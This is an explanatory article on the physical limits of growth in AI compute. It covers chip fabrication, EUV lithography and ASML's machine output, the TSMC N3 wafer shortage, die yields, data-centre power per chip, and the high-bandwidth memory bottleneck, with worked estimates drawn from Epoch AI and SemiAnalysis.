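# Physical limits on AI compute: chip fabrication, materials, electricity and labour

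## How AI compute is built, and what it means to hit a limit

AI compute is the calculating capacity used to train and run AI models. It comes from AI accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, the best known of which are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Developers have improved their models largely by using more compute. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. Chip factories, memory plants, mines, power stations and the supply of electricians all grow far more slowly. Much of the debate about how fast AI will advance is over which of these will run short first, and when.

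### From wafer to working server

An accelerator starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) spends a few months printing billions of transistors on the disc, layer by layer. TSMC in Taiwan is the foundry for nearly all leading AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest layers.

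Saws then cut the wafer into dies. The logic die of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design that the industry still uses as a standard of comparison, covers a little over 800 square millimetres, so about sixty fit on a wafer. Some of those fail testing.

A logic die is not much use alone, because it processes data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to address this, stacking memory chips that sit right beside the logic die. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, joins the two on one base to complete the accelerator.

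Server makers mount the accelerators on boards with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. A standard server holds eight H100s, while a liquid-cooled rack holds 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. The racks go to a data centre, which needs a power supply, transformers and cooling plant before the racks can run. Technicians wire the machines together and replace whatever breaks in the years afterwards.

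### Units for calculation

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Total computation is measured in FLOP and speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), though people often confuse the two. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers and half that on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take a single H100 about 320 years at its 8-bit peak.

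Chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI instead counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak 8-bit rate by the H100's. In the worked example in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is slower, and about one and a half of them make one H100e.

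H100e is based on a chip's paper specification and leaves out memory, which matters a good deal for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks and must keep a long record of earlier steps available. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's work, describes an index that estimates how many such requests a chip can serve at once. By that index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, but only about two and a half times as many peak 8-bit operations. Across all the AI chips in the world, capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. But when Epoch AI tested the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. H100e remains the common unit because it is simple, but it probably understates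 recent gains in running models (inference) more than in training them.

### Units for electricity

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate, like speed, while a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is an amount, like distance. Drawing 1 GW for one hour uses 1 GWh, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8,760 GWh.

"A one-gigawatt data centre" can mean at least four things, and the numbers come out quite different:

- IT power is the most the computing equipment can draw.
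- Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. For its site estimates Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains, unless it has better evidence about a particular site.
- Actual draw is lower than either rating suggests, since machines idle and go down for maintenance.
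- Announced power is whatever the press release promised.

The first three can be compared using the 99 large AI sites in Epoch AI's database. Their computing equipment has a capacity of 15.7 GW, and overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, an average ratio of 1.3. Average use is typically 60–80% of total capacity, which would put the actual draw at roughly 12–16 GW.

Announced power should be discounted the most. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that developers will build half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, that half of those will reach their planned power, and that about 25% of the planned power will therefore be used. That figure seems somewhat low given these assumptions, because it leaves out the power used by sites that open at less than full size. Even so, adding up announcements is a poor way to predict future compute.

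### How many chips a gigawatt carries

An H100 can draw 700 W. In a 2024 study of how far training could scale, Epoch AI added the rest of the server, the network, the cooling and the losses in power distribution, and arrived at 1,700 W per chip. So

$$\frac{1\ \text{GW}}{1.7\ \text{kW per H100}} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW}}{1.7\ \text{kW}} \approx 590{,}000\ \text{H100s}.$$

The step from 700 W to 1,700 W, a factor of 2.4, is the uncertain part of the calculation. Epoch AI uses "roughly twice" in its chip-sales notes and 2.5 in its estimate of worldwide AI power. A factor of 2 would give about 710,000 H100s per gigawatt, and a factor of 2.5 about 570,000. The true number is probably nearer 570,000, since Epoch AI's *AI energy use* separately finds that GPUs account for about 40% of an AI data centre's power, which also implies a factor of 2.5.

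Few buyers now fill a gigawatt with H100s. By late 2025 Nvidia was selling more than ten Blackwell chips for every H100 or H200, on Epoch AI's figures. The Blackwell B300 draws twice as much as an H100 but has 2.5 times its peak rate, so a gigawatt holds fewer chips and more compute. Take Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Epoch AI credits it with 1.475 million H100e on 1,246 MW of IT power. With a PUE of 1.4 that is about 850,000 H100e per gigawatt of facility power. (This isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI usually infers a site's compute from its power or the other way round. The ratio mostly restates how efficient the newer servers are.)

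The same conversion works for a whole company. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100e. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's additions each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, and used the power per GPU of the usual server for each chip.

### Three meanings of "limit"

Of the limits set by physics, latency bears most directly on training. A model learns in sequential steps, and each step takes some minimum time because data must pass forward through the network's layers and corrections must pass back. Developers can put more data through each step, but past a certain batch size the extra data improves the model little. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that latency limits a single training run to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, at least 150,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.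 Physics doesn't fix this ceiling entirely, because different network layouts or faster links would raise it.

Lead times are a different kind of limit. Physics would allow the world ten times as many chip factories, but nobody can have them next year. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years from the start of construction, with a range of 1 to 3.6 years among the sites it followed. Schedules also slip. Late in 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026, the last of them in July. Two of the five, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta, still fall short on its current IT-power figures and default overheads. Companies also spend money well before the capacity is ready. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to the chip analyst Dylan Patel that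 four technology companies planned $600 billion of capital spending in one year, enough to rent nearly 50 GW for a year, though nobody was about to switch on that much. Much of the spending was for later years.

Other limits are matters of cost or consent, where a project is physically possible but someone declines to pay for it or allow it. When Amazon sought 960 MW directly from a nuclear plant already operating in Pennsylvania, two utilities asked regulators to hold it to 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A case study of Anthropic on the same page concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. However, one very well-funded company is weak evidence for the rest of the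 industry, and the page also reports that five of the biggest spenders are on course to invest more than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026.

### Stocks and flows

Installed chips are a stock, and the chips sold each quarter are the flow that adds to it. If the flow grows 2.5-fold a year, the last year's sales make up 60% of all the compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and the last two years' make up 84%. This is why Epoch AI can ignore worn-out chips in its totals with little error.

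It also means that the stock keeps growing for some time after sales slow. If sales stopped growing tomorrow and held level, the stock would still grow about 1.9-fold over the next year and 1.5-fold the year after. A shortage can therefore already be limiting sales while total installed compute climbs steeply. Something like the early part of this pattern was visible in 2026. The whole stock's capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, but the chips sold in the newest quarter added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier.

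Chips also start running some time after they are sold, and Epoch AI assumes a delay of three months. It counted 20.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold through the end of 2025. At 2.5-fold yearly growth, the last three months' sales are a fifth of that total, so about 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year.

ASML's yearly output of machines adds to the stock installed in chip factories. That stock determines how many wafers are made each year, and those wafers add to the stock of chips. Halving ASML's output for a year would therefore barely reduce that year's chip production, but it would cause a lasting loss later.

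### The binding constraint

If every accelerator needs fixed amounts of several inputs, then the input in shortest supply sets the output. Write $S_i$ for the year's supply of input $i$ and $a_i$ for the amount that one unit of compute requires:

$$\text{new compute} = \min_i \frac{S_i}{a_i}$$

The supply figures in this one-year example are invented, but the requirements are those of an H100, which uses one logic die, five working stacks of HBM and 1.7 kW of power.

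| Input | Supply | Need per chip | Chips this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 8.0 million | 1 | 8.0 million |
| Packaging slots | 7.5 million | 1 | 7.5 million |
| Power | 12 GW | 1.7 kW | 7.1 million |
| HBM stacks | 30 million | 5 | 6.0 million |

Memory is the limit in this example, so the industry makes 6 million accelerators. Doubling the supply of logic dies would not increase that number. Raising HBM output by a third, to 40 million stacks, would increase it by only about 18%, because power would then cap the total at 7.1 million. Removing one bottleneck allows growth only until the next one is reached. Real cases are similar. In August 2024, Epoch AI judged that packaging and HBM were holding back chip production, but it expected power to be the first limit at the end of the decade.

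The formula is too strict for several reasons, one of which is that developers can substitute some inputs for others. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's speed and a similar amount of memory, so the memory needed per unit of compute depends on which chip a developer buys. A developer without enough power in one place can also spread a training run over several sites and pay for network links instead.

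Efficiency gains also shrink the $a_i$. AI hardware does roughly 40% more work per unit of energy each year. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the compute in those shipments doubled because the mix had moved to a more powerful design. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives both figures. A compute forecast based on the number of chips would have been much too low.

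AI firms can also grow by taking inputs from other buyers. Before ChatGPT, factories made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that chip factories' ability to switch designs let AI grow much faster than the industry as a whole. Data centre capacity could also shift to AI, which accounted for only about 8% of the North American total at the end of 2023. Once AI firms take most of an input, however, AI's growth has to slow towards the growth rate of that input's total supply.

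The same goes for a single AI company. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could expand faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in late 2026, but some of its gains came from outbidding other buyers, which does not add to the world's compute.

### The pace in 2026

Epoch AI publishes three growth rates that are easy to confuse.

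| Series | What it counts | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Peak 8-bit compute of all AI chips sold each quarter | 9 months | 2.5× |
| Largest site, compute | Peak 8-bit compute of the biggest single data centre | 7 months | 3.3× |
| Largest site, power | IT power capacity of the biggest single data centre | 10 months | 2.3× |

Epoch AI estimates chip sales by dividing Nvidia's and AMD's revenue by estimated prices, working out Google's purchases from Broadcom's statements, inferring Amazon's numbers largely from the size of its data centres, and relying on outside analysts for Huawei. It then converts the figures to H100e and fits an exponential curve to the flow of sales. Most individual entries are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way. Sales grew at roughly 6× a year in 2023. An estimate from January 2026 gave a doubling time of seven months,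 but it used data going back to 2022 and so included the 2023 surge. There are hints that growth has slowed further within the period since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant. It notes that buyers may have been between chip generations, with Nvidia yet to book any sales of its new Rubin chips.

The single-site figures come from satellite pictures, permits and company statements. Analysts often estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment visible on the roof or beside the building, then multiply by the efficiency of the chips that the owner usually buys. The compute trend rests on ten record-holders since August 2024, starting with a Google site in Nebraska with about 80,000 H100e, and random errors of the expected size could put growth anywhere between 2.3× and 5.1× a year. The seven-month doubling time is therefore rough, but it fits the power series well,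 because dividing the yearly growth in compute (3.3×) by the yearly growth in power (2.3×) gives about 1.4×, which matches the yearly improvement in energy efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for the leading machines of earlier years.

The biggest site has been able to grow faster than chip sales because it uses only part of the world's supply. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 2 million H100e, more than all of Colossus 2. World chip supply therefore probably doesn't limit any one site at present. Finding enough power and finishing the buildings in one place are likelier obstacles. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, if it keeps to schedule. The biggest site's compute would then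 have doubled about every eleven months from Colossus 2's present size.

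## Logic wafers and the machines that print them

Epoch AI estimates that AI accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 10% of the world's most advanced wafer output in 2025, and that memory and packaging limited chip production more than wafers did that year. By March 2026, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis were ranking advanced wafers among the biggest constraints on AI. Demand had jumped, and wafer factories (fabs) take longer to expand than almost anything else in the supply chain.

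### Making a wafer

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of wiring above. To make one layer, machines first coat the wafer with a thin film of metal or insulator (deposition). They cover the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects the layer's pattern onto the resist from a mask, which works like a stencil. Developer fluid washes away the exposed resist, and etching removes the film wherever the resist is gone. For some layers, the etch comes first and metal fills the grooves afterwards. Cleaning, polishing and measurement follow, and then the cycle starts again for the next layer.

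Patel estimates that a 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography and thousands of steps in all. Each layer is built on the one before, so a fab can process many wafers at once but can't speed up any single wafer much. At a little over a day per round, a wafer takes about three months. Epoch AI allows another ten weeks between the finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator, so an order takes at least five months to become a product, even when the fab has room for it.

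About 20 of the 70 rounds use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The others use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose longer wavelength is good enough for the coarser layers.

### Why an EUV machine is hard to build

Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres, while EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, which no ordinary laser or lamp can supply at the necessary power. ASML's EUV machine drops beads of molten tin into a vacuum chamber and hits each one with three laser pulses. The first two spread and shape the bead, and the third makes it so hot that it gives off EUV light.

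Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the whole light path in a vacuum. Each mirror is coated with dozens of alternating films of molybdenum and silicon. Even a perfect mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections. A flaw in the films or a slight error in the mirror's curve ruins the image.

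Then there is the motion. The machine exposes a field of 26 by 33 mm, moves to the next, and repeats this dozens of times across the wafer. During each exposure the mask and the wafer slide in opposite directions, with accelerations of around nine times gravity according to Patel. Every layer has to land within about 3 nanometres of the one below, which leaves each moving part an error of less than one nanometre. (The field also caps the size of a die at 26 × 33 = 858 square millimetres, which is why Nvidia's largest chips stop a little above 800 and its newer GPUs join two dies.)

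Few people can make these parts. The German firm Zeiss makes the optics, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand of its staff work on them. Each machine uses some 18 mirrors, so 60 machines a year require about a thousand. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planeloads and builds it again, which takes months.

### How many good dies a wafer gives

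A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 88 dies of 800 square millimetres if rectangles could tile a disc. They can't, and the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable. A standard approximation for a usable diameter *d* and die area *A* is

$$N \approx \frac{\pi (d/2)^2}{A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}} = \frac{\pi (147)^2}{800} - \frac{\pi \times 294}{40} \approx 85 - 23 = 62.$$

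Some of the 62 will have defects, such as a speck of dust or a broken wire. If defects fall at random with an average density *D* per square centimetre, a die of area *A* collects *AD* of them on average, and the chance that it collects none is

$$Y = e^{-AD}.$$

Yield falls exponentially with die area, so it is much lower for large dies than for small ones. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a 1 square centimetre phone chip has a yield of 90%, while an 8 square centimetre accelerator die has a yield of 45%.

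Chip designers reduce this problem with redundancy. Most of an accelerator die consists of many copies of the same calculating unit, and a die with a few defective copies still works if the maker switches them off. Nvidia's H100 has 144 of these units on the die and is sold with 132 switched on. With this redundancy, a die fails only if a defect hits a part that has no spare. The table is based on such parts covering 30% of the die's area. That share and the defect densities are invented.

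| Defects per cm² | Perfect dies | Good dies per wafer, no salvage | Good dies per wafer, with salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 42 | 55 |
| 0.10 | 45% | 28 | 49 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 13 | 38 |

Salvage matters most when a process is new and has many defects. In the bottom row, it triples the number of dies Nvidia could sell. Real defects also cluster, which leaves more dies defect-free than the formula predicts. Epoch AI's model uses yields of 50–85% for advanced dies, with larger dies near the low end.

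Wafer prices do little to limit AI compute. Epoch AI puts the price of a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000, so each good die costs around $400 if the wafer yields 49 and $700 if it yields 28, while the finished accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars. AI companies would pay more for wafers if that increased the supply.

### The N3 shortage

N3 is TSMC's 3-nanometre family, though the number only labels a generation and no longer measures anything on the chip. Production began in 2023, and for its first years N3 mostly served phones and PCs. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes how almost every accelerator maker then moved to N3 at the same time. Google's TPU v7 was already on N3 in 2025. Nvidia is moving from the older 5-nanometre family to N3 with Rubin, and Amazon is doing the same with Trainium3. AMD and Meta are also using N3. It was the obvious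 next step because N2, the following generation, was so far suited mainly to phone chips.

A Rubin rack also uses N3 for its central processors, for the switches that link the GPUs, and for much of its networking. Counting these chips as well as the accelerators, Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 10% for 2025 is not directly comparable, because it also covers the 5-nanometre family and counts only accelerators. But Epoch AI thinks that Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers that year than all four accelerator designers together, so the shift towards AI within N3 was clearly very large.

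TSMC was slow to prepare for this. Its yearly capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Nvidia had signed firm orders early. But Google asked for more late in 2025 and, according to Patel, learned that it could get perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026.

New machines alone would not have solved the problem, because TSMC had no cleanroom space for them. Chip tools need a cleanroom's filtered air and steady floors, and Patel estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build. Chiam and colleagues judged that TSMC could not fully meet N3 demand for two years. In the meantime, it was running its lines beyond their rated capacity and sending some layers to other fabs for processing.

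Customers can also take wafers from one another. Phone makers were due 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If weak phone sales freed a quarter of them, Chiam and colleagues reckoned, TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, provided that memory and packaging were available. That works out at

$$\frac{700{,}000\ \text{GPUs}}{0.25 \times 437{,}000\ \text{wafers}} \approx 6.4\ \text{Rubin GPUs per wafer},$$

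which looks absurdly low for a wafer with room for 62 large dies. Each Rubin GPU needs two of them, though, which leaves 31 pairs, and Epoch AI's yields cut that to somewhere between 15 and 26. Much of the remaining gap is probably the GPU's share of all the other N3 chips in the rack, with low yields on a new product adding to it. A separate SemiAnalysis figure fits too. Patel puts a gigawatt of Rubin at 55,000 N3 wafers, and at 6.4 GPUs per wafer that is 350,000 GPUs drawing 2.8 kW each, cooling and networking included. An H100 needs about 1.7 kW on the same basis, so this is believable.

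By October 2026 TSMC was building as fast as it could. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, published a Chinese transcript of its quarterly call, in which the chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that nearly 20 fabs were under construction worldwide. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a generation once it reaches its target. For N3 it has broken that habit:

| New N3 fab | Volume production due |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
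| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, one more | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to N3 work, which needs no new building. This seems to have raised N3 output already. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, N3 rose from 25% to 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue, while the 5-nanometre family fell from 36% to 28% (周, 2026, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*). If wafers made up the same share of total revenue as in late 2025, N3 brought in about $13 billion in the third quarter, against $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Higher prices may explain some of the increase, but TSMC probably also sold many more N3 wafers.

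TSMC has also raised its planned investment for 2026, from close to $56 billion in April to $60–64 billion in July. The finance chief, Wendell Huang, kept that range in October and said spending over 2026–28 would exceed that of the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). But Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports spending of $40.6 billion in the first nine months. To reach even the bottom of its range, TSMC would have to spend over $19 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than in the third.

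### Patel's argument for an EUV ceiling

TSMC can put up more buildings within a few years. In his March 2026 interview Patel argued that by 2028 or 2029 the limit would instead be ASML's output of EUV machines.

Patel began with lead times. Shortages of packaging, power and data centres eased fairly quickly because these are simpler to build than chip fabs. AI firms had also grown by taking over capacity that once served phones and PCs, but he thought this source was exhausted because Nvidia was now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Making more AI chips would then require more fabs and more machines to fill them.

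The rest is arithmetic, where a "pass" is one exposure of a whole wafer in an EUV machine.

| Step | Patel's inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers for 1 GW of Rubin | 55,000 wafers × 20 passes | 1.1 million passes |
| Other wafers for the same gigawatt | 6,000 at 5 nanometres, 170,000 of memory | about 0.9 million passes |
| A machine's work in one year | 75 passes an hour, 90% of the time | 590,000 passes |
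| Machines per gigawatt per year | 2.0 million ÷ 590,000 | 3.4, which he rounds to 3.5 |
| Machines by the end of 2030 | 250–300 now, plus 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030 | about 700 |
| Ceiling | 700 ÷ 3.5 | 200 GW of AI chips a year |

The sums are right, given the inputs. The 0.9 million passes for other wafers are mostly memory, at roughly five passes a wafer.

Each year's wafer output depends on the whole installed stock of machines, so dividing that stock by 3.5 gives the gigawatts of chips that can be printed in a year. One machine prints enough wafers for about 0.3 GW of chips a year and often runs for a decade or more. The 100 machines that ASML might ship in 2030 would therefore add nearly 30 GW a year to the world's capacity.

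This calculation slightly overstates the ceiling, because machines delivered during 2030 can't print for all of that year, particularly when reassembly takes months. Counting only the machines delivered by the end of 2029, perhaps 610, lowers the ceiling to about 175 GW.

Patel expected the United States to add about 20 GW in 2026, and pointed out that the 52 GW a year that OpenAI's Sam Altman wants by 2030 is only about a quarter of the 200 GW ceiling. But the compute in AI chips sold has been rising about 2.5-fold a year and efficiency about 1.4-fold, so the power that new chips need has been rising about 1.8-fold. Starting from 20 GW, four years at that pace gives just over 200 GW in 2030. Patel's date depends on that growth continuing and on every EUV machine in the world being used for AI.

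### ASML's own figures

ASML has since announced plans for more capacity than Patel expected. In its July results, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 low-NA machines (the standard EUV type) in 2026, planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028. That implies about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 shipped in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Patel had expected ASML to pass 100 only around the end of the decade.

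The faster schedule raises the ceiling only slightly, because most of the 2030 fleet already exists or is on order. If ASML ships 65 machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in each of the next three years, the total by the end of 2030 would be about 755 instead of 700, which would raise Patel's ceiling from 200 GW to 215 GW.

Customers want still more machines. In April 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised shareholders that the company would avoid becoming the bottleneck "by all possible means". In October he said that supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). ASML was considering perhaps a dozen machines beyond the 110, and some customers were already asking about 2029 and 2030. The machine shortage has therefore come about a year earlier than Patel forecast.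 It will affect chips later, because a machine missing in 2027 reduces wafer output from 2028 onwards.

Customers sometimes order more than they need when they fear a shortage, so part of the demand could be over-ordering. ASML now asks for large down payments, which should discourage this. A collapse in AI investment would end the shortage, and in October several investors were worried about such a collapse.

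Fouquet disagrees with Patel about the cause. Patel stressed the optics and said Zeiss had not tried to expand on the scale AI would need. Fouquet told investors that Zeiss and the other suppliers were not the limiting factor. ASML's remedies are consistent with Fouquet's account, since they concern its own floor space and assembly time. It is shortening the time each machine spends in the assembly hall and has begun a second campus. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) dates the first phase of that campus to 2029.

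Paying more for EUV machines would not give ASML another assembly hall in 2027, even though chipmakers could pay several times the current price with little effect on AI companies' costs. ASML's third-quarter sales work out at about $270 million per EUV machine, so the three and a half machines needed for a gigawatt cost around $1 billion. Patel puts the cost of the gigawatt itself at about $50 billion.

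### Faster machines

Patel's figure of 75 passes an hour is the one most open to challenge. ASML rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour and a successor, due in early 2027, at 260. If the whole fleet ran at 230 wafers an hour, the ceiling would be about 600 GW.

EUV machines almost certainly don't average 230 wafers an hour in use. Ratings assume a modest dose of light, while the finest layers need more, so the stage has to scan more slowly. Older machines are also slower. As a rough check, Epoch AI's counts put world output in 2025 at about 1.4 million wafers at 3 nanometres and 2.4 million at 5 nanometres. At 20 passes for each 3-nanometre wafer and around 14, a typical figure, for each 5-nanometre wafer, that is some 62 million passes. A fleet of 250 machines could manage about 150 million a year at Patel's 75 wafers an hour, and 450 million at 230 an hour. Memory, other generations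 and development work must account for some of the difference, but they can't account for the nearly 400 million passes left over at the higher speed. Patel's figure looks about right as an average for machines in use, and may even be too high.

For simplicity, Patel left out improvements to that average. ASML sells upgrades for installed machines, which raise output without a new cleanroom and arrive sooner than new machines would. If upgrades and newer models raised the fleet's average by a quarter, 200 GW would become 250 GW.

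High-NA machines, the next generation, gather light over a wider angle, so they can print in one exposure patterns that would otherwise take several. Each costs about $400 million. Intel already uses them in volume production for some layers of its 18A chips, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Samsung plans to start in 2028, first with memory. TSMC is waiting until 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and the cost acceptable. High-NA halves the exposure field, so an 800 square millimetre die no longer fits in one exposure. Larger masks could restore the full field, and TSMC has scheduled those for 2031. High-NA will therefore do little for AI logic before the date of Patel's ceiling.

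### Older fabs and chips without EUV

Patel's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested making AI chips in older fabs, since the world has a lot of 7-nanometre capacity and most of it doesn't depend on EUV. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the later B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion. That is only about a threefold gain, and some of it came from better design that engineers could also use on the older process. By this estimate, old fabs might supply another 50 or 100 GW.

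Dylan Patel replied that a chip's peak speed is a poor predictor of its speed in use. A large model runs across many chips, sometimes more than a hundred. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and around a tenth of that between racks. Older processes fit less on each die, so more data has to move over the slower links between chips and racks. He said two Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Kimi, run about 20 times faster on Blackwell than on the H100's generation when responses must be fast, although Blackwell's peak speed is only two or three times as high.

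That example fits Patel's case poorly, because both generations come from the same process family. Engineers achieved the 20-fold gain through networking, memory and design, without smaller transistors. Patel accepts that some of the gain would carry over to a 7-nanometre chip, which could also join several dies in one package as Huawei has done, but he insists that not all of it would. He also accepts that companies might build such chips despite their higher cost and electricity use if compute became valuable enough.

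Chipmakers can also print finer patterns with DUV by splitting one layer across several masks and exposing, etching and aligning for each. Chinese fabs make 7-nanometre chips this way. Each extra mask adds steps that take time and can introduce defects, which lowers yields. The method also requires more DUV machines. ASML expects to make around 130 of the immersion DUV machines used for this in 2026, plans the same 30% increases as for EUV, and doesn't expect those to meet demand either.

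Old fabs are already in use, including the capacity that is easiest to redirect. TSMC is shifting work among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines, and each 5-nanometre tool it converts to 3-nanometre production can no longer make older chips.

A milder version of the idea has worked before. TSMC's first N3 process was expensive, and the second, N3E, used far fewer EUV layers but was somewhat less dense. The number of passes per wafer is partly a design choice, so a foundry short of machines has reason to choose fewer.

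### More compute from each wafer, and wafers from phones

Patel's ceiling is measured in gigawatts. If efficiency keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, a gigawatt of chips made in 2030 will do nearly four times the work of one made in 2026. The compute added each year would therefore keep growing even if chip output stayed at 200 GW a year, as long as a gigawatt still took about two million passes. Designers might need more silicon per watt to get those gains, and the ceiling in gigawatts would then fall.

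The remaining source is the wafers that other industries use. Patel was too quick to call it exhausted, since his own firm forecasts that AI's share of N3 will rise by more than 25 percentage points between 2026 and 2027. But less of it is left than before. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips and ordinary processors, made up 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and phones made up 21%. If computing took every wafer that now goes into phones, cars and gadgets, TSMC's revenue from computing would grow by less than half, and this could happen only once.

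After that, growth in compute from new AI chips would have to come from more and faster machines and from more compute per wafer. ASML's plans imply that the fleet of machines will grow about 25% a year through 2028. If machines also get 10% faster each year, which is a guess, and efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, compute from new chips could rise about 1.9-fold a year, compared with roughly 2.5-fold now.

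## High-bandwidth memory and chip packaging

AI accelerators used close to 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging in 2025. At the end of 2026, the memory shortage is more serious than the packaging shortage and has spread to the ordinary memory chips in phones and laptops.

### Why accelerators need HBM

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that it multiplies its data by. Take a model of 80 billion weights at one byte each, which would fill the 80 GB of memory on an H100. The chip reads about 3 terabytes a second, and each weight needs a multiplication and an addition, so

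$$t_{\text{read}} \approx \frac{80\ \text{GB}}{3{,}000\ \text{GB/s}} \approx 27\ \text{ms}, \qquad t_{\text{calculate}} \approx \frac{160 \times 10^{9}\ \text{FLOP}}{2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 0.08\ \text{ms}.$$

When a chip serves one user, reading the model's weights from memory takes over 300 times as long as calculating with them. Operators close much of this gap by serving many users at once, because one read of the weights serves them all. But each request also has its own cache, a record of the text so far, which the chip rereads for every token. This cache grows with the conversation. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) concluded in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that memory speed limits most text generation more than arithmetic does.

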